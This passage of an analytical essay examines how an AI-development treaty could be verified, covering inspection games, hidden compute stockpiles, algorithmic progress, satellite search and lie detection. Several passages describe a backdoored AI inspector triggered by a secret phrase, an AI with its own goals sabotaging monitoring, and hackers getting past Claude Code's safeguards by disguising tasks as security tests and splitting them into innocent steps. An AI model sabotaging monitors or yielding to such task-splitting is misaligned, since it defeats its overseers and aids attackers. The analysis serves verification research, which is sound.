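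The penalty appears only in the first line. If governments double it, inspectors can deter cheating with half as many inspections, so they cut back, and cheating continues at the same rate. The paper treats this as a limitation of the classical theory and turns to an evolutionary model. But the danger also exists in ordinary politics, where governments can use a few quiet years to justify cutting an inspectorate's budget.

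One remedy is for the inspector to commit to an inspection plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that the inspected party will then act legally for as long as inspections remain. A treaty could provide this commitment by fixing the number of inspections and their funding for many years.

The words "as long as inspections remain" are important because a state can count the visits. Suppose inspectors visit a declared data center once a year, on a random day. A state that waits for the visit before starting a 100-day training run can finish it before the year ends, with no risk of another visit, in 73% of years. If inspectors instead have a 2% chance of visiting each week, regardless of when they last came, they still average about one visit a year, but any 100-day run has about a 25% chance of overlapping with one.

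The gain from a covert project is the hardest quantity to estimate. A government might accept almost any penalty if it expects advanced AI to bring it lasting military dominance, but it has no reason to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, if it expects that AI to escape human control. In the discussion of Plan A, one reader argued that neither the United States nor China would attempt a covert project if both were frightened enough to sign such a deal. Another replied that each could still gain by going slightly beyond the limit, so fear would lead them to set a lower limit and then cheat on that. The first answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. Under past arms agreements, some countries have done so and others have cheated.

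MIRI expects leaders who take the danger seriously to impose very large penalties, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. It also expects them to demand more intrusive inspections whenever the existing ones leave too much doubt. But a threat to bomb a hidden site works only if the other side can learn where the site is, and the threat could lead to war between nuclear powers. A state that doubts anyone would carry it out will expect a much smaller penalty.

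### What 500,000 hidden chips could do

A project that stays hidden may achieve little. In the Plan A branch with a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide. According to a member of the AI Futures Project, roughly half of the world's total goes to AI research and development. The hidden project therefore has about 1/200 of the computing power that would otherwise go to AI research.

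One reader found the resulting timetable baffling. In the scenario, if there were no deal, superintelligence would arrive about a year after the date when the pause would have begun. As the reader understood it, the hidden project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044, so it would take more than ten years to do what looked like one year's work. The group answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has far less of it. Astral Codex Ten likewise reports a calculation that a hidden military project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

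A simple model shows how sensitive this result is. It is much cruder than the group's own model:

years needed = years at full speed × (research chips without a deal ÷ hidden chips)^a

The exponent *a* describes how strongly progress depends on computing power. If *a* = 1, a project with half the chips takes twice as long, while if *a* = 0, the number of chips has no effect on how long it takes. The table assumes one year of work at full speed on 100 million H100e and a 10% yearly chance of discovery.

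| Exponent *a* | Years needed with 500,000 H100e | Chance of staying hidden that long | Years needed with 1.5 million H100e | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 60% | 3.5 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 23% | 8 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 1% | 19 | 14% |

The figure of "over a decade" fits an exponent of about 0.5. No one has measured the exponent for research toward superintelligence, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would cut the time needed by almost two thirds. The table also leaves out chip failures, which would slow the project. At a 10% annual failure rate, only about 174,000 of the 500,000 chips would still work after ten years. Nor does the table include the possibility that a project that builds good AI researchers could use them to speed up its own work.

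All the times in the table would halve if the deal came when only six months of full-speed work remained. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon, since verification would become harder once AI systems could do much of the research themselves.

Plan A can succeed even if a hidden project eventually reaches superintelligence. Its lawful developers are supposed to get there in 2040, after years of safety research, so a hidden project that succeeds in 2044 would be too late to dominate them. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent projects. This argument is much weaker under an agreement that keeps lawful development stopped, because a hidden project could then overtake everyone even if it moved slowly.

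### Better algorithms

The decade-long estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as they have historically, a given result would need about 1/59,000 as much computing power after ten years. The table shows how much hardware running today's methods would match 500,000 H100e running the improved methods, ignoring chip failures.

| Algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain over ten years | Hardware needed to match 500,000 H100e |
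|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 59,000-fold | 30 billion H100e |
| Half that rate | 243-fold | 120 million H100e |
| A third of that rate | 39-fold | 19 million H100e |

If research progressed at half the historical rate, the hidden project would end the decade with the equivalent of more computing power than the whole world used for AI research in 2029. At a third of the rate, it would have about a fifth as much. These are gains in repeating known results, so they may not carry over fully to systems nobody has built. Even so, a fairly small difference in how well governments slow research could determine whether a hidden stock is dangerous.

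Under Plan A, developers must publish their research, so a hidden project can use it too. The AI Futures Project accepts some of this leakage and wants lawful progress to come mainly from adding chips, because chips don't leak. It also expects companies to invest less in research that their competitors can copy. Advances such as a new model design spread easily, but a huge collection of training problems or software designed for a particular chip is harder to copy.

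Critics doubt that regulators could slow algorithmic progress enough. One reader imagined officials in several countries arguing for months over whether a modest-looking improvement broke the rules, while everyone copied the improvement, and guessed that regulation could slow progress by no more than a factor of two. According to another reader, one of the scenario's authors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation because transparency alone wouldn't be enough.

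The objection is most serious if someone discovers a completely new kind of algorithm. Some estimates put the computation in a human brain at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, about the top speed of one H100. If an algorithm could learn as efficiently as a brain does, 500,000 chips might be far more than a hidden project needed. Keeping the research secret wouldn't necessarily solve this. One reader proposed restricting the most sensitive research to cleared scientists, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then know about any breakthrough, and each could run many superintelligent systems without the other finding out.

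Nobody can show that such an algorithm is close or that it is impossible. If one were found, it would undermine any agreement that relies on controlling chips, whether or not a hidden project already existed. It would also make hidden sites much harder to find, and finding them is already the weakest part of monitoring.

### Stolen models and small leads

A hidden project can also start from published models or steal better ones. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, tells a US commission that China's motives for stealing AI are growing, partly because leading models have begun to offer a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. His example is Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders could not freely test, so a government that wanted to know the model's capabilities would have to steal it. He lists model weights (a trained model's parameters), algorithms and practical knowledge of training among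 the likely targets.

A project that started from stolen weights and ran 500,000 H100e at 40% utilization would reach the MIRI draft's limit on post-training in about eight minutes. It could also use the chips to run copies of the stolen model for AI research. If each copy needed eight chips, the project could run 62,500 at once.

Stealing a model helps a hidden project catch up, but it doesn't by itself put the project ahead. To build a better model, the state still needs experiments and training runs, which its shortage of chips limits. Theft is more dangerous when the best existing models are already close to automating AI research, because the state then has less work left to reach that point.

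People also disagree about how large a lead the state needs. One reader argued that a somewhat smarter AI wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic, because turning it into military power would mean building robots, factories and more computing capacity, which other countries would notice and could bomb. The same reader thought a hidden AI would be more dangerous under Plan A than in a world without large data centers, because it could help its owner seize part of the enormous lawful stock of chips and robots that already exists under Plan A.

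The need for visible factories is a good reason to doubt that a small lead would quickly bring world domination. But hacking and intelligence work require no new factories, and a state using a model for them has every reason to keep it secret. Lohn notes that the AI hacking company XBow found more vulnerabilities than any human on a public leaderboard for security researchers. A hidden model only a year ahead at finding vulnerabilities could still do serious damage.

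### Restricting research as well as chips

MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) would escape monitoring under its draft agreement, but stresses that nobody knows. It expects the number to shrink as chips wear out and investigators find more of them. Because the agreement can't guarantee that every chip will be found, MIRI also wants to restrict research that makes AI more capable or more efficient.

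Controlling chips would not stop this research, because much of it needs only a server or two. In an early study that MIRI cites, about two thirds of recent innovations used less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, and about two thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP in experiments. So even perfect enforcement of the draft's chip limits would block only about a third of such work.

A reader in the Plan A discussion claimed instead that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. The reader gave no evidence, and MIRI's figure comes from one study with many caveats. The two figures may also describe different stages of research, inventing a method and testing it in a large model.

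MIRI's draft would make that second stage harder. It would require developers to include their code in reports on training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and to use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. This would prevent a hidden project from testing its ideas in lawful data centers, though it could still test them on its own chips.

The other half of the proposal concerns people. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and guesses that progress might fall to a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. In the table above, that slowdown would reduce the gain from 59,000-fold to 39-fold. To check that companies had changed their work, governments could place auditors inside them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by keeping two inspectors at each nuclear plant.

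A state could still assign lesser-known scientists to a hidden project, and they would keep making progress after everyone else stopped. MIRI admits that it has not precisely defined restricted research or settled on a way to verify compliance. When a reader made a similar but stricter proposal, the AI Futures Project replied that limiting what researchers may say to each other would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

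If lawful research stopped, governments would no longer know what a hidden project might have achieved. MIRI discusses running a closely supervised "shadow" project that uses only as many chips as a secret one might have. This would show roughly how far a cheating state could have got, but it would also produce the capabilities that the agreement is meant to prevent. The author is undecided about whether it is a good idea.

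### If governments dismantled most chips

A reader of Plan A proposed going further and scrapping a large share of existing AI chips, along with chip factories and the most advanced chipmaking machines. The reader estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years, so a collapse of the agreement would not immediately restart the race. Officials would also find it easier to watch for new factories than to judge whether a research paper was dangerous.

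A member of the AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem with hidden chips. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.05% as large as a lawful stock of 200 million. If governments dismantled 99.9% of the lawful chips, 200,000 would remain, and the secret cluster would be half as large as the lawful stock. A project using that cluster could make slow progress for years while diplomats argued over how to restart AI development safely, and might eventually automate AI research before anyone else.

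The reader replied that chips mostly break after about five years and that a hidden project could not replace them. Of 100,000 hidden chips, about 60,000 would still work after ten years at a 5% annual failure rate, but only about 20,000 at 15%. The reader also expected spies to find the project and other countries to bomb it, because governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would be unlikely to tolerate another country cheating. The group's member did not think the answer was obvious.

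Dismantling chips also removes a possible response to cheating. Governments that keep a large stock of monitored chips can quickly outpace a hidden project once they discover it, although the same stock would let a race resume if the agreement collapsed. They could reduce the risk by dismantling chips in stages and keeping enough in monitored storage to outmatch the largest hidden stock that inspectors couldn't yet rule out.

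## Whether better AI favors detection or concealment

Both sides will have AI. Inspectors could use it to search every satellite image of a rival's territory, compare trade, power and financial records, and read millions of documents in any language. An AI inspector might review secret data and report only a verdict, and an AI lie detector might make interviews more reliable. A hidden project could use AI to plan inconspicuous purchases, write consistent false records, break into monitoring systems, train the same model on fewer chips, and replace employees who might talk. Researchers have measured parts of a few of these abilities, mostly on subjects that weren't trying to hide, and the rest is conjecture.

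### Searching every satellite image

AI can search far more ground than people can. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, or 27 million squares with sides of 600 meters. If analysts spent ten seconds on each square, about 37 of them would need a year to search the whole country once. Searching it every month would take more than 400 analysts, while software could repeat the search whenever new images arrived. One full set of images would cost $144 million at about $15 per square kilometer, the lowest commercial price given by the Federation of American Scientists.

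*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven AI models recognize infrastructure from space. Its F1 score combines the share of real data centers a model finds with the share of its data-center labels that are correct. Data centers scored 77.6%, behind only airports and train stations. Many types of power site scored between 27.5% and 46.2%, which is a problem because analysts use substations and generators to tell data centers from warehouses.

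This task was easier than finding a hidden site. Each image was centered on a known facility, and the model only had to choose its type. A real search also has to reject farms, apartment blocks and shopping centers. If the model wrongly flagged one in every thousand of China's 27 million squares, inspectors would have 27,000 false alarms. The images were also coarse. Each pixel covered 10 by 10 meters, so a building for 10,000 H100e would fill only about 20 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or less for identifying a data center's equipment. At 50 centimeters, the same building would fill about 8,000 pixels.

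Software can already map some things across the whole planet. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026) found an average of 85.2% of the known field area across 24 countries. But the software found no fields in a sample from two islands in the Azores. Landscapes that differ from the training images can cause failures like this, and the same could happen with data centers. For example, the Federation notes that substations in hot countries are sometimes indoors, so software trained on American sites might miss them.

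No published test appears to have measured how well automated search finds deliberately disguised data centers. The nearest evidence comes from smaller objects. In 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues showed that printed patterns on or around a car could make software much less likely to recognize it from above. A data center inside a steelworks wouldn't need such patterns, because its roof would look like any other steelworks roof. The evidence supports using AI search as a first filter for ordinary large sites, but there is almost no evidence about how it performs on disguised ones.

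### Comparing records and forging them

AI may help analysts more with records than with images. Five kinds of record make ten pairs to compare, while 50 kinds make 1,225 (50 × 49 ÷ 2). AI could check every pair for every factory in a country. A state that controls 40 of the 50 kinds can make those 40 agree. But 400 pairs would still include one kind of record that the state controls and one that it doesn't, such as a foreign supplier's order book.

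Better AI also helps a state falsify records. In the earlier example, a state that falsified five kinds of record for 100 days had a 39% chance of making at least one revealing mistake. If AI cut the rate of mistakes to a tenth, that chance would fall to about 5%. AI could also plan purchases so that each order looked normal for the company placing it, although it could not increase the number of manufacturers of advanced memory or large transformers.

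Nobody has measured whether AI helps detection more than concealment. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of the Chinese military's published requests to suppliers, found requests for technology to generate deepfakes and to detect them. These requests are evidence that the military wants such tools, but not that it has succeeded in getting them to work. AI would probably help forgers most inside a closed state and analysts most where goods and money cross a border.

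### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

Inspectors may need to check model code, customer data or military logs that no government would show a rival. An AI inspector might be able to check these records without showing them to the rival. The two governments would agree on a model and a fixed list of questions, and install the model in a sealed computer. The inspected state would load its records, the model would answer each question with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the computer would then erase everything except the answers.

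Scher and Thiergart think an AI system trusted by both sides could verify complicated claims without revealing the underlying data, but only if AI technology develops favorably. The AI Futures Project lists private AI auditing among the "AI Silver Bullet" technologies it wants researchers to speed up. No government has used such a system to verify an agreement.

The main difficulty is trusting the model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares this with inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights and code give no comparable outward sign of how it will behave.

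Whoever trained the AI inspector could have taught it to report compliance whenever a secret phrase appeared in the records. The other side could test it by planting 300 fake violations. If it found them all, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar violations in normal use. But the test wouldn't show how it responds to a phrase the testers don't know. Scher and Thiergart also warn that an AI system with goals of its own might sabotage the monitoring it was supposed to protect.

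Using two AI models, one from each side, would reduce the risk of missing a violation if either model could trigger a human inspection. It would also double the risk of a false accusation, and the inspected state would have to give its rival's model access to its secrets. For now, AI seems more useful for choosing which records human inspectors should examine than for making the final judgment.

### Detecting lies

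An accurate lie detector would help detection more than any satellite, because a hidden project depends on people keeping a secret. In the Plan A scenario, governments become very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of better lie detectors.

Progress on detecting lies and malicious intent has been poor so far. In 2008, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied whether sensors could detect malicious intent from a person's body or behavior, and concluded that a technological solution was far off, according to Aftergood (2021). MIT Technology Review was similarly skeptical of AI lie detectors in *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020).

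More recent AI models have not solved the problem. In 2025, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published 12 experiments in which AI judged recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. On average, it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the true statements. Its accuracy on an equal mix of lies and truths would be about 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Even a weak lie detector could help inspectors judge a whole organization. Suppose a future detector flags 20% of staff at an honest laboratory and 35% at a laboratory with a secret. If inspectors interview 100 people at each, they should expect about 20 flags at the first and 35 at the second, give or take four or five. That gap would be hard to explain by chance, even though a single flag would mean little.

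An AI lie detector would work only if inspectors knew how often it flagged honest staff in the same country, who may be just as frightened as the guilty. It would also fail if most employees believed the cover story, because they wouldn't be lying. And a state could buy the same detector and coach its scientists until they passed.

### Attacks on monitoring systems

There is better evidence that AI can hack. The Cipher Brief describes a campaign against about 30 organizations, including government agencies, that Anthropic attributed with high confidence to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for 80 to 90% of the work. To get past its safeguards, they presented the tasks as routine security tests and split the attack into small, innocent-looking steps. A state could use the same method to get a foreign AI model to help plan a hidden project.

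The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the cyber abilities of leading models and has reported rapid improvement. But a high score on these tests doesn't show that a model could defeat a sealed power meter surrounded by cameras.

Scher and Thiergart expect AI to make the most dangerous kind of attacker more common. Security planners currently imagine such an attacker as having 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. A major state might instead use 100,000 AI systems if they matched human experts. Defenders could use AI too, but while engineers can correct a software flaw in days, replacing a flawed monitor on millions of chips could take years.

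The inspecting side could use the same AI to break into a hidden project and copy its files. The project can make this harder by disconnecting its computers, while a monitoring device has to communicate with someone outside. This gives concealment some advantage in hacking, but a limited one, because a monitor that suddenly stops reporting will attract attention.

### Replacing the people who might talk

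Splitting a project among small sites defeats many kinds of monitoring, but Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs to remain useful even then. A state that replaced its researchers with AI would weaken those programs too.

Scher and Thiergart think AI may take over some of this work relatively early, because progress in algorithms comes largely from standard research and engineering. But even if AI did a quarter of the work, a project might still need more than three quarters of its researchers, because people might have to choose the experiments and check the results.

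The effect on secrecy could still become large. In the earlier example, a team of 300 had a 26% chance of a leak each year if each member had a 0.1% chance of talking. That chance would fall to about 20% with a quarter fewer people, and to 3% with 90% fewer. If replacing each researcher took one copy of an AI model running on eight chips, replacing 270 people would take 2,160 chips, or about 2% of a 100,000-chip site.

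AI can't yet replace everyone who would know about such a site. People still have to build it, guard it and repair its hardware, and they would know the building exists even if they didn't know what the chips were for. More of the project's knowledge would also be in files, which spies can copy in bulk.

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for present systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A state could train its own model without such refusals, so this would mainly stop it from getting help from foreign models.

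### How better analysis can cost inspectors access

Better analysis helps inspectors, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that it can also make an agreement harder to reach. Any measurement that helps inspectors check compliance may also reveal other information, and better AI extracts more from the same data. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a war.

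Inspectors can learn a lot even from one-word answers. If they can choose each question after hearing the last answer, twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one item from a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). An inspected state also has to consider what future AI might learn from data its rival has kept.

Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, leaving inspectors less certain that it is complying. Critics at home use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds up the loop because it improves both detection and espionage.

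His historical example is the early 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty and spying each side would accept, and the treaty signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

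To slow the loop, Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring system separates the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state can check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. He also wants governments to test monitoring methods jointly before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades on similar preparation for the 1996 nuclear test ban, which is far too long for AI.

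Daley's argument is plausible but untested, because no state has yet had to grant this kind of access. The US–China dialogue on AI announced in September 2026 has no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). There is also an opposing effect, because a state has less to lose by showing inspectors a laboratory's logs if a rival can already work out the laboratory's schedule from satellite images and job advertisements. None of this helps against a state that never joins the agreement, since it grants no access.

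### Submarines and mobile missiles

The closest well-studied parallel is the concealment of nuclear weapons. Missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles are supposed to be so hard to find that no enemy could destroy them all in a surprise attack. For about a decade, strategists have argued over whether better sensors and computers will change this.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons were already making protected targets easier to destroy, and that satellites, drones and faster data processing were making hidden ones easier to find. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University, went further on submarines and judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s.

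Skeptics stress that the hider can respond. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States probably could not destroy most of China's nuclear force, partly because China could take countermeasures. Owen Cote of MIT argued in 2019 that American missile submarines would remain very hard to find.

Simple physics helps explain why better technology can favor either detection or concealment. A missile truck moving at 50 kilometers per hour could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 2,000 square kilometers half an hour after a satellite photographs it. If more satellites provide an image every five minutes, the circle shrinks to about 55 square kilometers. Quieter engines, by contrast, help submarines hide. As a rough rule, if a submarine becomes 100 times quieter, a sensor can detect it from only a tenth of the distance. Each sensor then covers a hundredth of the area, so the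 searcher needs 100 times as many.

The balance between detection and concealment can reverse, as it did during the Cold War. For years, the United States could track noisy Soviet submarines across the Atlantic with underwater microphones. The Soviet Union then made its submarines much quieter, probably helped by information about American tracking from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy.

Inspectors looking for a data center have an easier job in two respects than an attacker hunting missile trucks. A data center stays in place, so inspectors can take months to examine it. They also don't have to find every site. If the chances are independent, an attacker with a 95% chance of finding each of 50 trucks has only an 8% chance of finding them all (0.95^50). Inspectors with a 5% chance of finding each of 50 hidden sites have a 92% chance of finding at least one.

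Monitors looking for secret AI development have a harder job in one respect than those looking for mobile missiles. A missile truck's purpose is obvious once someone finds it, but a data center may be legal. The comparison also draws on an unsettled dispute over whether a surprise attack could destroy a nuclear force. No one has tried, so both sides rely on models, exercises and partial records.

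### What decides the balance

The answer depends largely on which side has the stronger AI. If lawful development continues, the inspecting side can use far more chips and better models than a hidden project can. An agreement that stops the development of larger models would limit the inspectors' AI too, and a successful hidden project might then have the best AI in the world. That lead would matter less for satellite search than for hacking or an AI inspector, because software that recognizes buildings usually takes much less computing to train than a leading language model.

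Concealment is also easier when the state has access to the detector. Guthrie and colleagues designed their benchmark for open use, which lets other researchers check and improve on their results. It would also let a state photograph its own site, run the best published model on the image, and keep changing the roof until the model missed it. If each design independently had a 20% chance of evading detection, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one that did. Intelligence agencies can prevent this by keeping their software and sensors secret. A treaty body would find that harder, because the inspected state will want to examine any tool that could be used to accuse it.

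A state can't test its concealment against detectors that don't exist yet. Satellite companies and governments keep old images, so better software in 2030 could search photographs of a building site taken in 2027. The state would have to hide the construction from every later generation of AI as well as from today's. The inspected state that Daley describes worries about the same stored data.

Physical limits constrain both sides. A state can't use AI to avoid releasing heat from a large site, and monitors can't use it to recover information their sensors never recorded. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Teague and colleagues showed that the warming from an underwater site can be indistinguishable from the sea's natural variation. Better AI wouldn't make the chips in the container or the underwater warming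 visible in an ordinary photograph, though it might find other evidence, such as the invoice for the container.

### How the answer changes with time

The remaining factor is whether the computing power needed for a violation falls faster than search methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a monitoring method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden sites to be the first method to reach that point.

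Take a dangerous capability that needs 100,000 H100e in one building today. At their rough figure of one kilowatt per H100e, the site would draw 100 megawatts. Suppose automated search can find sites down to 10 megawatts, so the project starts out ten times too large to hide from it. The time until it becomes small enough is:

years = ln(power needed today ÷ smallest findable power) ÷ ln(yearly fall in power needed ÷ yearly improvement in search)

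Here ln is the natural logarithm. If algorithms cut the required computing threefold each year and search doesn't improve, the answer is ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.1 years. If the size of the smallest findable site also halves each year, the answer is ln(10) ÷ ln(1.5), or about 5.7 years.

The table includes two variations. In one, the state can obtain the latest chips, so it also benefits from the 1.6-fold yearly gain in computing per watt that Scher and Thiergart cite. In the other, restrictions on research slow algorithmic progress to a third of its historical rate, or about 1.44-fold a year. Throughout the table, the smallest site that a search can detect is assumed to stay at or above 0.1 megawatts, the size of the container.

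| Algorithms and chips | Yearly fall in power needed | Search doesn't improve | Smallest findable site halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical progress, old chips | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Historical progress, latest chips | 4.8-fold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| Slower progress, old chips | 1.44-fold | 6.3 years | 19 years |
| Slower progress, latest chips | 2.3-fold | 2.8 years | 8.3 years |

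Only the historical rates for algorithms and chips come from measurements. The assumption that the smallest site a search can find halves in size each year is a guess, and that rate may be too fast, since the signs that distinguish a data center fade quickly below 10 megawatts. The calculation also assumes that the site looks like an ordinary data center. If the state disguised it as a factory, the search might fail from the start.

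On these assumptions, AI search favors detection at first and concealment later. Slowing research while also keeping new chips away from the project lengthens the period that favors detection from 2.6 years to 19, a larger gain than better search provides.

A state that splits the project into the twenty 5,000-chip sites described earlier wouldn't need better algorithms to keep each site below the 10-megawatt limit. Inspectors would then have to rely mainly on chip records, payments and people, where AI's effect is much less certain.
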